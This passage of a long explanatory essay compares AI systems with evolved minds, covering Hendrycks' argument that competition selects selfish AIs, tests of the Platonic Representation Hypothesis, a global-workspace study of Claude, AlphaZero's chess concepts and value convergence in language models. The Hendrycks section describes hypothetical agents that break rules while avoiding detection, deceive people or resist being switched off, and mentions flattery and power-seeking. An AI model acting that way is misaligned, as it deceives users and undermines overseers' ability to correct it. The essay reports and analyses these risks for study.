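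An LLM would have a further difficulty, because Millidge's theory starts from the learner's own pain and pleasure. A model that earns reward for correct computer code may have nothing comparable to extend to a grieving person. Developers often train chatbots with a program called a reward model, but it predicts which answers people will prefer, not the chatbot's own future pleasure. Millidge expected strong optimisation to remove any accidental empathy, and he proposed this empathy as a starting point that developers could detect and strengthen. On either man's view, an AI would probably need deliberate work by its developers to have lasting sympathy, unless it learned something similar from human text.

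### Competition between AI systems

AI systems may not always escape natural selection. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies could recreate it. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, so it can occur without genes or sex. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more than others.

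Hendrycks expects the winning AIs to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so its company tends to make more money and other companies copy it. Agents that deceive people or resist being switched off might spread for similar reasons. AI generations could also be very short, so changes that would take animals thousands of years might take AI one year.

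The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, helps to show when this would happen:

*change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term is selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change in the trait, *Δz*, between an individual and its copies.

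Suppose half of all agents bend the rules and get copied 10% more often in each generation. If every copy behaves like its original, the rule-benders' share rises from 50% to 52.4% after one generation and to about 91% after 24. If developers find and correct 5% of the rule-benders in each generation, the share instead settles at 45%. If they correct 10%, the rule-benders slowly disappear. These figures are invented, but they show that a small competitive advantage can change a population if nobody intervenes, and that moderate intervention can prevent this. The outcome depends on how well developers can recognise the trait.

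In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less like evolution in the wild as intelligent agents take more control of it. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people breed animals for traits such as docility. If the comparison holds, even ruthless competition between companies might favour obedient AI, because customers want obedience. However, in his 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven source of selfishness that works as well in computers as in living things. He considers such selection a better reason for concern than the argument that any intelligent system will seek power.

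The forum post *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* takes the contrast with evolution further, arguing that evolved and constructed agents will have predictably different motives, and that a constructed agent that does not serve its makers has a design flaw they should correct. This is reasonable for machines whose motives engineers specify directly. But developers of current AI are more like breeders than engineers, because they mostly reward behaviour and cannot simply write in a motive.

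*Evolvable AI* (Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry thinks the paper exaggerates how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller and colleagues, 2026) responds with the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. The principle is a reason to prepare but isn't evidence about how close the danger is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes the more practical point that regulators need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve.

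AI evolution also need not work like biological evolution. In its account of work by Müller and colleagues, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this inheritance of learned improvements from ordinary selection between variants, and adds a third case in which AI agents themselves direct the search for improvements. This third case fits the comparison with domestication poorly, because intelligent agents would still direct the process but would not be the people its results are supposed to serve.

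Selection by people, as in breeding, can favor false appearances whenever customers or developers cannot tell a good result from one that only looks good. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits on which separate AI systems might converge, since either can persuade people to adopt a product. Karpathy's point about flattery is a mild example of merely appearing useful.

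### Humanlike does not mean safe

If AI did converge on animal motives, people might have more to fear from it. Selection gave animals attachment, but also coercion and infanticide, as the dolphins show. Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide accounts for a quarter of lion cub deaths, and adds that cuckoos trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. Both behaviours spread because they help the animals leave more offspring, which doesn't require malice.

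Karpathy's list of animal drives also mixes power and dominance with bonding and play. An AI with none of these drives would be alien, but it would also have no urge to outrank anyone. It could still seek power as a means to some other goal, as Bostrom warned, and it would have no affection to restrain it. Whether such an AI would be safer than a humanlike one depends on its goals and on how much power it has.

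Empathy does not guarantee kindness either. Millidge points out that most humans have empathy and still wage war. He describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents in which both groups first responded to the pain of people on either side. Their brains then reduced the response to the other side's pain and increased the response to their own side's. An AI that fully inherited human empathy might also inherit this selectiveness, and could end up caring more about other AI systems than about people.

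Understanding other people's feelings is also useful for harming them. Byrnes imagines someone who is very good at seeing things from other people's perspectives and uses this skill to capture and torture them. The table suggests that current training encourages such understanding much more than it encourages attachment.

A similar gap could exist for moral concepts. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, some people believe that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have learned a general concept of goodness. If so, that concept might remain reliable in much more powerful systems. But it might match the human concept only in familiar situations, and the two could diverge when a powerful AI searched for whatever best fitted its own concept. One reader of the post added that having a concept is different from having the corresponding motive. People understand both selfishness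 and altruism without being wholly selfish or altruistic, and an AI could accurately distinguish good actions from bad ones without preferring the good ones.

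## Internal representations in trained networks compared with brains

If the physical world and limited computation push every learner towards similar concepts, trained networks and brains should have similar representations. Researchers can test this by comparing the activity of units in an artificial network with recordings from neurons.

*Evolution of Brains and Computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) gives two reasons why brains and computers resemble each other. Some solutions follow from mathematical or physical constraints, so evolution and engineers both arrive at them. Engineers copied others from brains. Only the first kind is convergence. A copied feature is more like homology, because it gives no evidence of what engineers would build if they had never seen a brain.

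The basic unit of artificial networks is mostly copied from the biological neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and they showed that networks of such neurons can carry out any logical operation. Modern networks descend from that model. But Solé and Seoane point out that genes that regulate each other inside a cell also tend to respond at a threshold. Those thresholds were not copied from neurons, so thresholds may be useful in many kinds of system.

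Wiring is a clearer case of constraint. Brains and computer chips both roughly follow Rent's rule:

*C = k × Nᵖ*

Here *C* is the number of connections between a block of *N* components and everything outside it, *k* is the average number of connections per component, and *p* lies between 0 and 1. If *k* is 4 and *p* is 0.75, a block of 16 components has 32 outside connections and a block of 256 has 256, which is 8 times as many connections for 16 times as many components. Chip designers had their own reasons to save wire, so this is convergence, but only in physical layout, since a chip that follows the rule can run any program.

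### Vision and navigation

Edge detectors are probably the best example of convergence in representations, though detecting edges is only the first step in seeing. Many neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to bars or edges at a particular angle. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe patches of natural photographs with as few active components as possible, and it developed similar detectors although they had not programmed it to look for edges. Networks that learn to classify photographs develop them too. Solé and Seoane cite an analysis of natural images in which edge detectors picked out the simplest and most salient features, which would explain why such different systems develop them.

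Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) studied a much later step in visual processing. They showed the same images to monkeys and artificial networks, then tried to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of a network's units. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in those responses, though the network itself had not been trained on brain recordings.

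Engineers had borrowed the layered design of these networks from the visual cortex, so some of the likeness comes from copying. But copying doesn't easily explain why better networks matched the neurons more closely, since weaker ones had a similar design. A more serious problem is that a weighted sum of thousands of units is very flexible. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues have since warned that such fits can give high scores to networks that are not especially brainlike.

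Schaeffer had already taken part in a dispute about grid cells. These neurons, first found in rats, fire whenever the animal reaches one of many points that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in networks trained to keep track of their position from their own movements, as did a team at the AI company DeepMind that year. Li, Deng and Wang, in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), reproduced the patterns in networks that navigated by vision, "under a proper setting of training parameters", and also found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks.

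Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete argued in 2022 that the grid-like units resulted mostly from those settings, which the modellers had chosen. They trained many networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but very few developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on how the modellers encoded the position that the network had to output. They did not appear when the output was plain coordinates. They could appear when the network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that each fire in one location, if the modellers gave each cell a surrounding ring of inhibition.

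Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on one of the earlier models, replied that their theory predicted which settings should produce hexagons, and that hexagons appeared in those cases and no others. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the theory's predictions were only sometimes right. They also argued that tracking position does not by itself produce grid cells, and both sides' results support this. The convergence therefore depends on certain conditions, as it does for the body shape of sharks and dolphins. The two sides still dispute whether brains meet those conditions for the same reasons as the networks.

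*Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) starts from conditions that would make sense for any brain: activity cannot be negative or unlimited, different places must be easy to tell apart, and a step north must have the same meaning wherever the animal starts. Hexagonal grids are the best solution under these conditions. This result is better evidence for a constraint than grids in a network whose settings were chosen after the modellers knew what they hoped to find. Even so, the title of a review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), suggests that researchers have not agreed on what grid cells are for.

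### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much more general claim that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, so networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text should come to represent that world in the same way.

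A network turns each item into a list of numbers, which lets researchers measure how similar it treats any two items as being. To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures with captions. They found each picture's *k* nearest neighbours among the pictures, found its caption's *k* nearest neighbours among the captions, and counted how many were the same:

*overlap = number of shared neighbours ÷ k*

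The final score is the average over all items. If there are 1,000 items with 10 neighbours each, and two networks share an average of 2 neighbours per item, they score 0.2. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, because each neighbour in one list has a 10 in 999 chance of being in the other.

Language models that were better at predicting text had more in common with vision networks. Huh and colleagues measured this as the share of nearest neighbours that two networks had in common, using 1,024 pairs of images and text from Wikipedia. The highest score was only 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that more than eight of every ten neighbours were different. They leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also compared 78 vision networks with each other and found that those that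 did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also show mathematically how convergence could happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which observations tend to occur together. The best possible network of this kind would base similarity on pointwise mutual information:

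*PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]*

Suppose cows and grass each appear in 10% of scenes. They would appear together in 1% of scenes by chance, so if they appear together in 5%, the ratio inside the brackets is 5. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, this ratio would be the same for pictures and words, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and words don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues note that words may never capture the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also admit that AI researchers often try to make systems that resemble people. This could produce convergence through what Solé and Seoane would call copying, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

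A further problem is that the models are trained on human data. In one of Huh and colleagues' examples, language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, and the colours that occur together in photographs give roughly the same arrangement. This agreement may reflect human vision and human choices, because people wrote the text, built the cameras to suit human eyes and chose what to photograph. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, might well arrange colours differently.

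### Tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the evidence for convergence came from how researchers had measured it. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and with longer lists some measures show similarity even between unrelated representations. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks therefore get 144 chances of a good match, while two 48-layer networks get 2,304.

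To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, reran the comparison each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall similarity. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks therefore seem to agree more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

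Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of about 1,000 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains only three cars, two networks may both pick the other two as neighbours of the first because nothing else is closer. With a million pictures, a vision network might pick a car in the same pose, while a language model might pick one of the same make.

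When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of neighbours that a vision network and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so using more items doesn't by itself explain the fall. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when the number of neighbours was set at 1% of the collection. The two kinds of network thus agree about broad categories, as one would expect if they learned from overlapping parts of the internet.

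Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the trend that Huh and colleagues reported had continued. It had not continued on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where recent models scored better but did not align better with vision. It had partly continued on the older benchmarks that Huh and colleagues used, although recent models score close to the maximum on those.

The disagreement could have arisen because captions leave out so much of a picture. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, and vision and language models still agreed much less closely than two vision networks do. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. Some of their own results complicate this conclusion. When they ranked all pairs of images by similarity, vision and language models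 reached 51–58% of the agreement between vision networks. Within single categories, where details should matter most, the models reached 77–85%.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) looked for structure that networks share beyond each item's nearest neighbour. One method is to join all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and count the links that two networks have in common. In the vision and language models it examined, links between nearest neighbours made up about 88% of the shared links. The networks shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but larger models were not shown to share more of them.

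There are also philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks organise meaning in similar ways, but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the networks are converging on, since the pattern of events in the world is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. If a network responds in the same way to cows and to the green fields they usually stand in, it might represent cows, fields, or either one, and we can't tell which from a similarity score. Two networks could therefore group the same pictures together without representing the same things.

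Most of this research uses still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly tested the hypothesis on networks that predict the results of an action. Animals must constantly make such predictions, so these networks would be a better comparison with brains.

### Where networks and people part ways

A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light. Scientists call such pairs metamers, and they show which differences a visual system ignores. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) created metamers for artificial networks. They started with a natural image or a speech recording, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of the network as the original. If the network ignored the same differences as people, a person should have been able to recognise the result.

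People often couldn't recognise metamers, which are artificial images or sounds that a network treats as the original object or word. Metamers made from a network's early layers were usually recognisable, but many of those from late layers looked or sounded like noise. This happened in vision and in hearing, and in networks trained with and without labels. Some changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

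These results are strong evidence against a close match between networks and human perception. They also show why the earlier comparisons can mislead. A network that predicted brain activity well did not necessarily have metamers that people could recognise, probably because the brain comparisons used ordinary images and sounds, and two systems can agree on those while differing widely on others. Other networks also often failed to recognise a network's metamers, largely the same ones that people failed to recognise. Each network had therefore learned idiosyncrasies that the task did not require, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all good networks arrive at one representation.

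Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) directly compared a form of selection with ordinary training and found that the two can produce networks with the same output but very different internal organisation. They took small picture-generating networks that people had bred on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, then trained other networks by the usual method to produce the same pictures. In the network bred to draw a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the whole image. These networks are tiny and each draws one picture, so the result may not apply to large models.

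### A workspace in language models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models had developed something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the human brain.

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness, such as those that keep us upright or work out the grammar of a sentence. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace has limited capacity, so pieces of information compete to enter.

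Gurnee and colleagues looked for information that a model is ready to put into words. A language model processes text in layers, each of which reads and updates a long list of numbers for every word. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers worked out which change to those numbers would, on average over 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to produce that word later. This method, which they call the Jacobian lens, let them read which words were active inside the model and swap one for another to see what changed.

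| Property of a workspace | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" inside it | The model names rugby |
| Control | Ask it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" becomes active inside the model but does not appear in its output |
| Reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
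| Broadcast | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change to fit China |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | It reports that the passage is in French but still continues it in Spanish |

In a larger set of reasoning questions, the swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% of the time in the other two. In the broadcast test, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They failed most often with number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens doesn't detect them properly.

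The result for report is not surprising, because the researchers built the lens to find words that the model was ready to output. But the method did not guarantee that the model would use the same representations for silent reasoning, or that it could continue a Spanish passage without them. These representations made up only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation of a typical concept. When the researchers swapped that part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

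Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, called the finding a landmark. They suggested that a workspace may be "a universal computational solution to the problem of flexible processing" that both brains and AI systems reach. They also pointed out that loops between brain areas keep information active in the human workspace, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word it produces. Other differences they listed are that the model has no body and does not form lasting memories from its conversations. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely. After reading a first draft of the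 commentary, Anthropic's team added experiments to test for this in the model, and found a similar all-or-nothing switch when its evidence was ambiguous.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, were more cautious in the same collection. They accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form a single system, because different ones might become available through separate mechanisms. The theory also includes specialised modules that the workspace connects, and Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have found clear equivalents. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind studying the inner workings of language models, repeated some of the experiments on a model whose weights are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example on another open model. The basic effect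 is therefore probably not unique to Claude. These results don't settle whether the models have experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

It is unclear whether the workspace counts as convergence. The engineers didn't plan it, so they didn't deliberately copy it from the brain. But they did design the list of numbers as a shared memory that every layer can read and write, so part of the broadcasting was built in. This design doesn't explain why the model relies on such a small part of the memory when it reasons.

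Inheritance from human data is harder to rule out. The models learned from text written by people, who constantly write down what they are thinking and who, if the theory is right, have a workspace. Learning to imitate such text might favour a similar division between what a model can report and what it does automatically. The best test would be to look for a workspace in a capable system that never learned from human text, such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. Researchers would need a different method, however, because the Jacobian lens works only on systems that use words.

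## The behaviour of AI systems trained with and without human data

Besides Claude's workspace, language models may have inherited other similarities to people from human data. A model that reasons, chooses or flatters as people do may have copied this from the many texts in which people do these things. Like homology in animals, a similarity inherited this way is not evidence of convergence. Karpathy concedes that this inheritance blurs his contrast between animals and LLMs.

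A species that inherits a trait usually also inherits the genes that build it, but a language model gets only what people wrote. It can copy what people do without copying how their brains do it, as a parrot can say a word without a human larynx. Copying is therefore a good reason to expect humanlike behaviour in situations like those in the data, but it is weak evidence that the model is organised like a human brain.

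A clean test of convergence on a trait requires a system trained without human examples on a task that humans or animals also face. Its designers must also not have built the trait in. No system with general intelligence meets these conditions, but some game-playing systems come close.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and learned chess only by playing against itself. For each position, its network estimates who will win and which moves deserve attention, and a search program then tries out sequences of moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network for concepts that human players use, such as king safety. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

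They treated a concept as a rule that gives a number for any position. One of the simplest gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of the more complicated ones from Stockfish, a chess engine into which programmers had written human knowledge. Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, they recorded the activity in each of the network's 20 layers and fitted a "probe" for each concept:

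*estimated concept = weighted sum of the layer's activity + constant*

A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, so the probe had to find the concept in a small part of the network and could not do much of the work itself. The researchers then tested it on 30,000 other positions. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

*r² = 1 − (probe's squared errors ÷ squared errors from always guessing the average)*

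A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Many concepts were much easier to find in the trained network than in the untrained one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer preprint of the study, reports that r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position exceeds 0.75 after ten layers in networks with at least 64,000 training steps. The researchers also estimated the value AlphaZero assigned to each piece, and after 128,000 steps these values were close to those that human beginners learn, although its training did not reward captures.

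AlphaZero learned the value of pieces first, as human beginners do, and the importance of king safety and mobility later. Kramnik reached a similar conclusion, before he had seen these results, from samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions. He thought that the version with 32,000 training steps beat the one with 16,000 because it could judge what pieces were worth, and that later versions were better at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

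A probe detects a correlation, so it can't show that the network uses a concept. It may have picked up something that tends to accompany the concept instead. The researchers also looked mainly for human concepts, much as psychologists look for human abilities in crows. They studied some of the network's activity without starting from a list of concepts, but this work was preliminary.

Some of AlphaZero's likeness to human players faded as it improved. After about 100,000 training steps, probes on the later layers became worse at recovering Stockfish's evaluation of material (the pieces each side has), and the match with its evaluation of threats also weakened. The network may have begun to store this information in a form that a simple probe can't read. It may also have come to judge positions differently from the humans who wrote Stockfish. If so, its concepts were most humanlike at an intermediate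 level of skill, and we should be careful about assuming that likeness grows with ability.

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, whereas those of human players became more varied over time. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing among them at random gives an uncertainty of log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started at about that level and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs. Nearly all recorded human games from before 1800 begin with the king's pawn moving two squares, which gives only 0.33 bits, but by the end of the twentieth century top players had reached 1.87 bits.

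Repeating a training run is a small-scale version of Gould's thought experiment about replaying the tape of life. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. Two runs preferred a knight move, with probabilities of 93% and 89%, and the other two preferred a pawn move, with 89% and 86%. Theorists consider these replies about equally good. The network's chess concepts developed in much the same way in both runs that the researchers probed. As with the bacteria and the coin tosses, the runs reached the same broad outcome but differed in which of the equally good details they settled on.

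AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess, a board laid out as a grid, a network suited to finding local patterns, and a search method. They did not give it the concepts of king safety or the value of a queen, but it learned both, which is strong evidence that a shared task can produce shared concepts without copying. However, AlphaZero and human players played the same human-invented game, with the same goal and against opponents near their own strength, much as sharks and dolphins live in the same water. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI systems whose tasks differ more from ours.

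### Chess ideas that were new to grandmasters

AlphaZero also has ideas that people seem to have missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for them by comparing the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered. They searched for a list of weights, *v*, that satisfied

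*v · a ≥ v · b*

at every step, where *a* is the network's activity in the chosen line and *b* its activity in a rejected one. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which usually involves few of the network's units. A list like this might stand for whatever made the chosen plan better.

They then filtered the concepts by trying to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the final version about the best move, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were no easier to describe with patterns from AlphaZero's games than with patterns from human games. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both steps.

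Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
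| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters' scores rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was tiny and the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect odd moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped rule this out.

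In one puzzle, AlphaZero gives up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Grandmasters do sacrifice queens, but usually for an immediate gain, whereas AlphaZero continues developing its pieces. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn which ideas belong in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero makes these connections more freely.

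The concepts that the researchers found in AlphaZero seem to be unusual combinations of familiar ones. This is weak evidence that people will be able to understand advanced AI, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn from a few examples. If AlphaZero also has concepts that no human could grasp, they would probably have discarded them.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of this work, also describes differences between AlphaZero's priorities during a game and those of human players. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and does not favour faster wins. The latter makes sense because a win counted the same in training however long it took, whereas people have reason to finish sooner because they get tired and play against a clock.

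AlphaZero's preference for material resembles the instrumental motives that Bostrom described. Having more pieces helps to win almost any game, so a system trained only to win learns to value them, and to give them up when something else helps more. People and AlphaZero converged on this motive without shared ancestry, but people seem more attached to their pieces than winning requires.

### Cooperation and tool use in simulations

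The two players in a chess game have opposite interests, so we can't learn from AlphaZero whether cooperation emerges without human examples. Researchers have studied this by putting several learning agents in a simulated world.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) had two agents collect apples in a game. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game, but firing earned no direct reward. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired often when apples were scarce. In a second game, the agents played wolves hunting prey and earned more if both were nearby when one caught it. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the hunting game. Greater ability therefore made the agents better at what each game rewarded, with no fixed effect on how they treated each other.

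The best-known example of emergent tool use comes from a 2019 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Teams of hiders and seekers played hundreds of millions of rounds of hide-and-seek in a virtual world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. The researchers did not reward the agents for touching objects. Each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve, much as in the social arms race that may have made some animals intelligent.

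The designers had still made tool use much easier by supplying objects of convenient sizes and simple actions for grabbing and locking them, whereas a crow has to work out how to hold a stick in its beak. They also gave each team a shared reward, so teammates had no reason to betray each other. The seekers found one strategy with no counterpart in animals. They could stand on a box and "surf" across the floor, because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it.

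More recent experiments have removed the shared reward. Many use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain in the short term by betraying the other. Selfish learners usually end up betraying each other. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2024) got selfish agents to cooperate by having them account for their partners' learning. Marissa Weis and colleagues (2026) dropped the special assumptions about how partners learn and trained agents with many different partners, so each agent had to adapt to its partner during the game. An agent that adapts can be pushed into accepting a bad deal, but when both agents adapted and could push each other this way, they learned to cooperate.

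This is good evidence that cooperation can arise without kinship, bodies or human examples, though this cooperation is much more limited than a raven's. The researchers chose a repeated game that rewards cooperation, and the agents learned a strategy that works well in it. We have no reason to think the agents would help a partner who could no longer benefit them. This is close to what we would expect if dealing with other agents produces social skill without loyalty.

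### Do language models converge on the same values?

Language models can answer questions about what they want, which makes their motives seem easier to study than an octopus's. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about a selection of these, presenting each pair in both orders.

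They then tried to explain each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the model values it. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*. The chance of preferring *x* to *y* is then

*P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the number in the square brackets is 1 and the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

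Larger models' choices fitted this description better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

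The models' values also became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers compared utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are in proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity rose substantially with scores on a general test of knowledge, even between different families of models. Most models also had similar political values.

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models' values converge because their training data overlaps, which would not show that intelligent minds in general converge on the same motives. Larger models learn more from that data, so they may all imitate the same source more closely. Developers also train their models to be helpful and inoffensive in much the same ways. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to train capable models on very different texts, such as collections from different centuries,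 and see whether their values still converged.

We also have good reasons to doubt that these answers measure motives. A model that knows most people would rather win a prize than break a leg can give consistent answers without wanting anything. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but we would expect the same result if the model only knew how good people think each outcome is. A stronger test would make the model give up something its training has rewarded, as Schnell's cuttlefish gave up a piece of prawn.

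Mazeika and colleagues made the models answer "A" or "B". If a model always answers "A" when it is unsure, it will pick each option half the time when the order is swapped, which looks the same as real indifference. Larger models may therefore seem more decisive partly because the order of the options affects them less.

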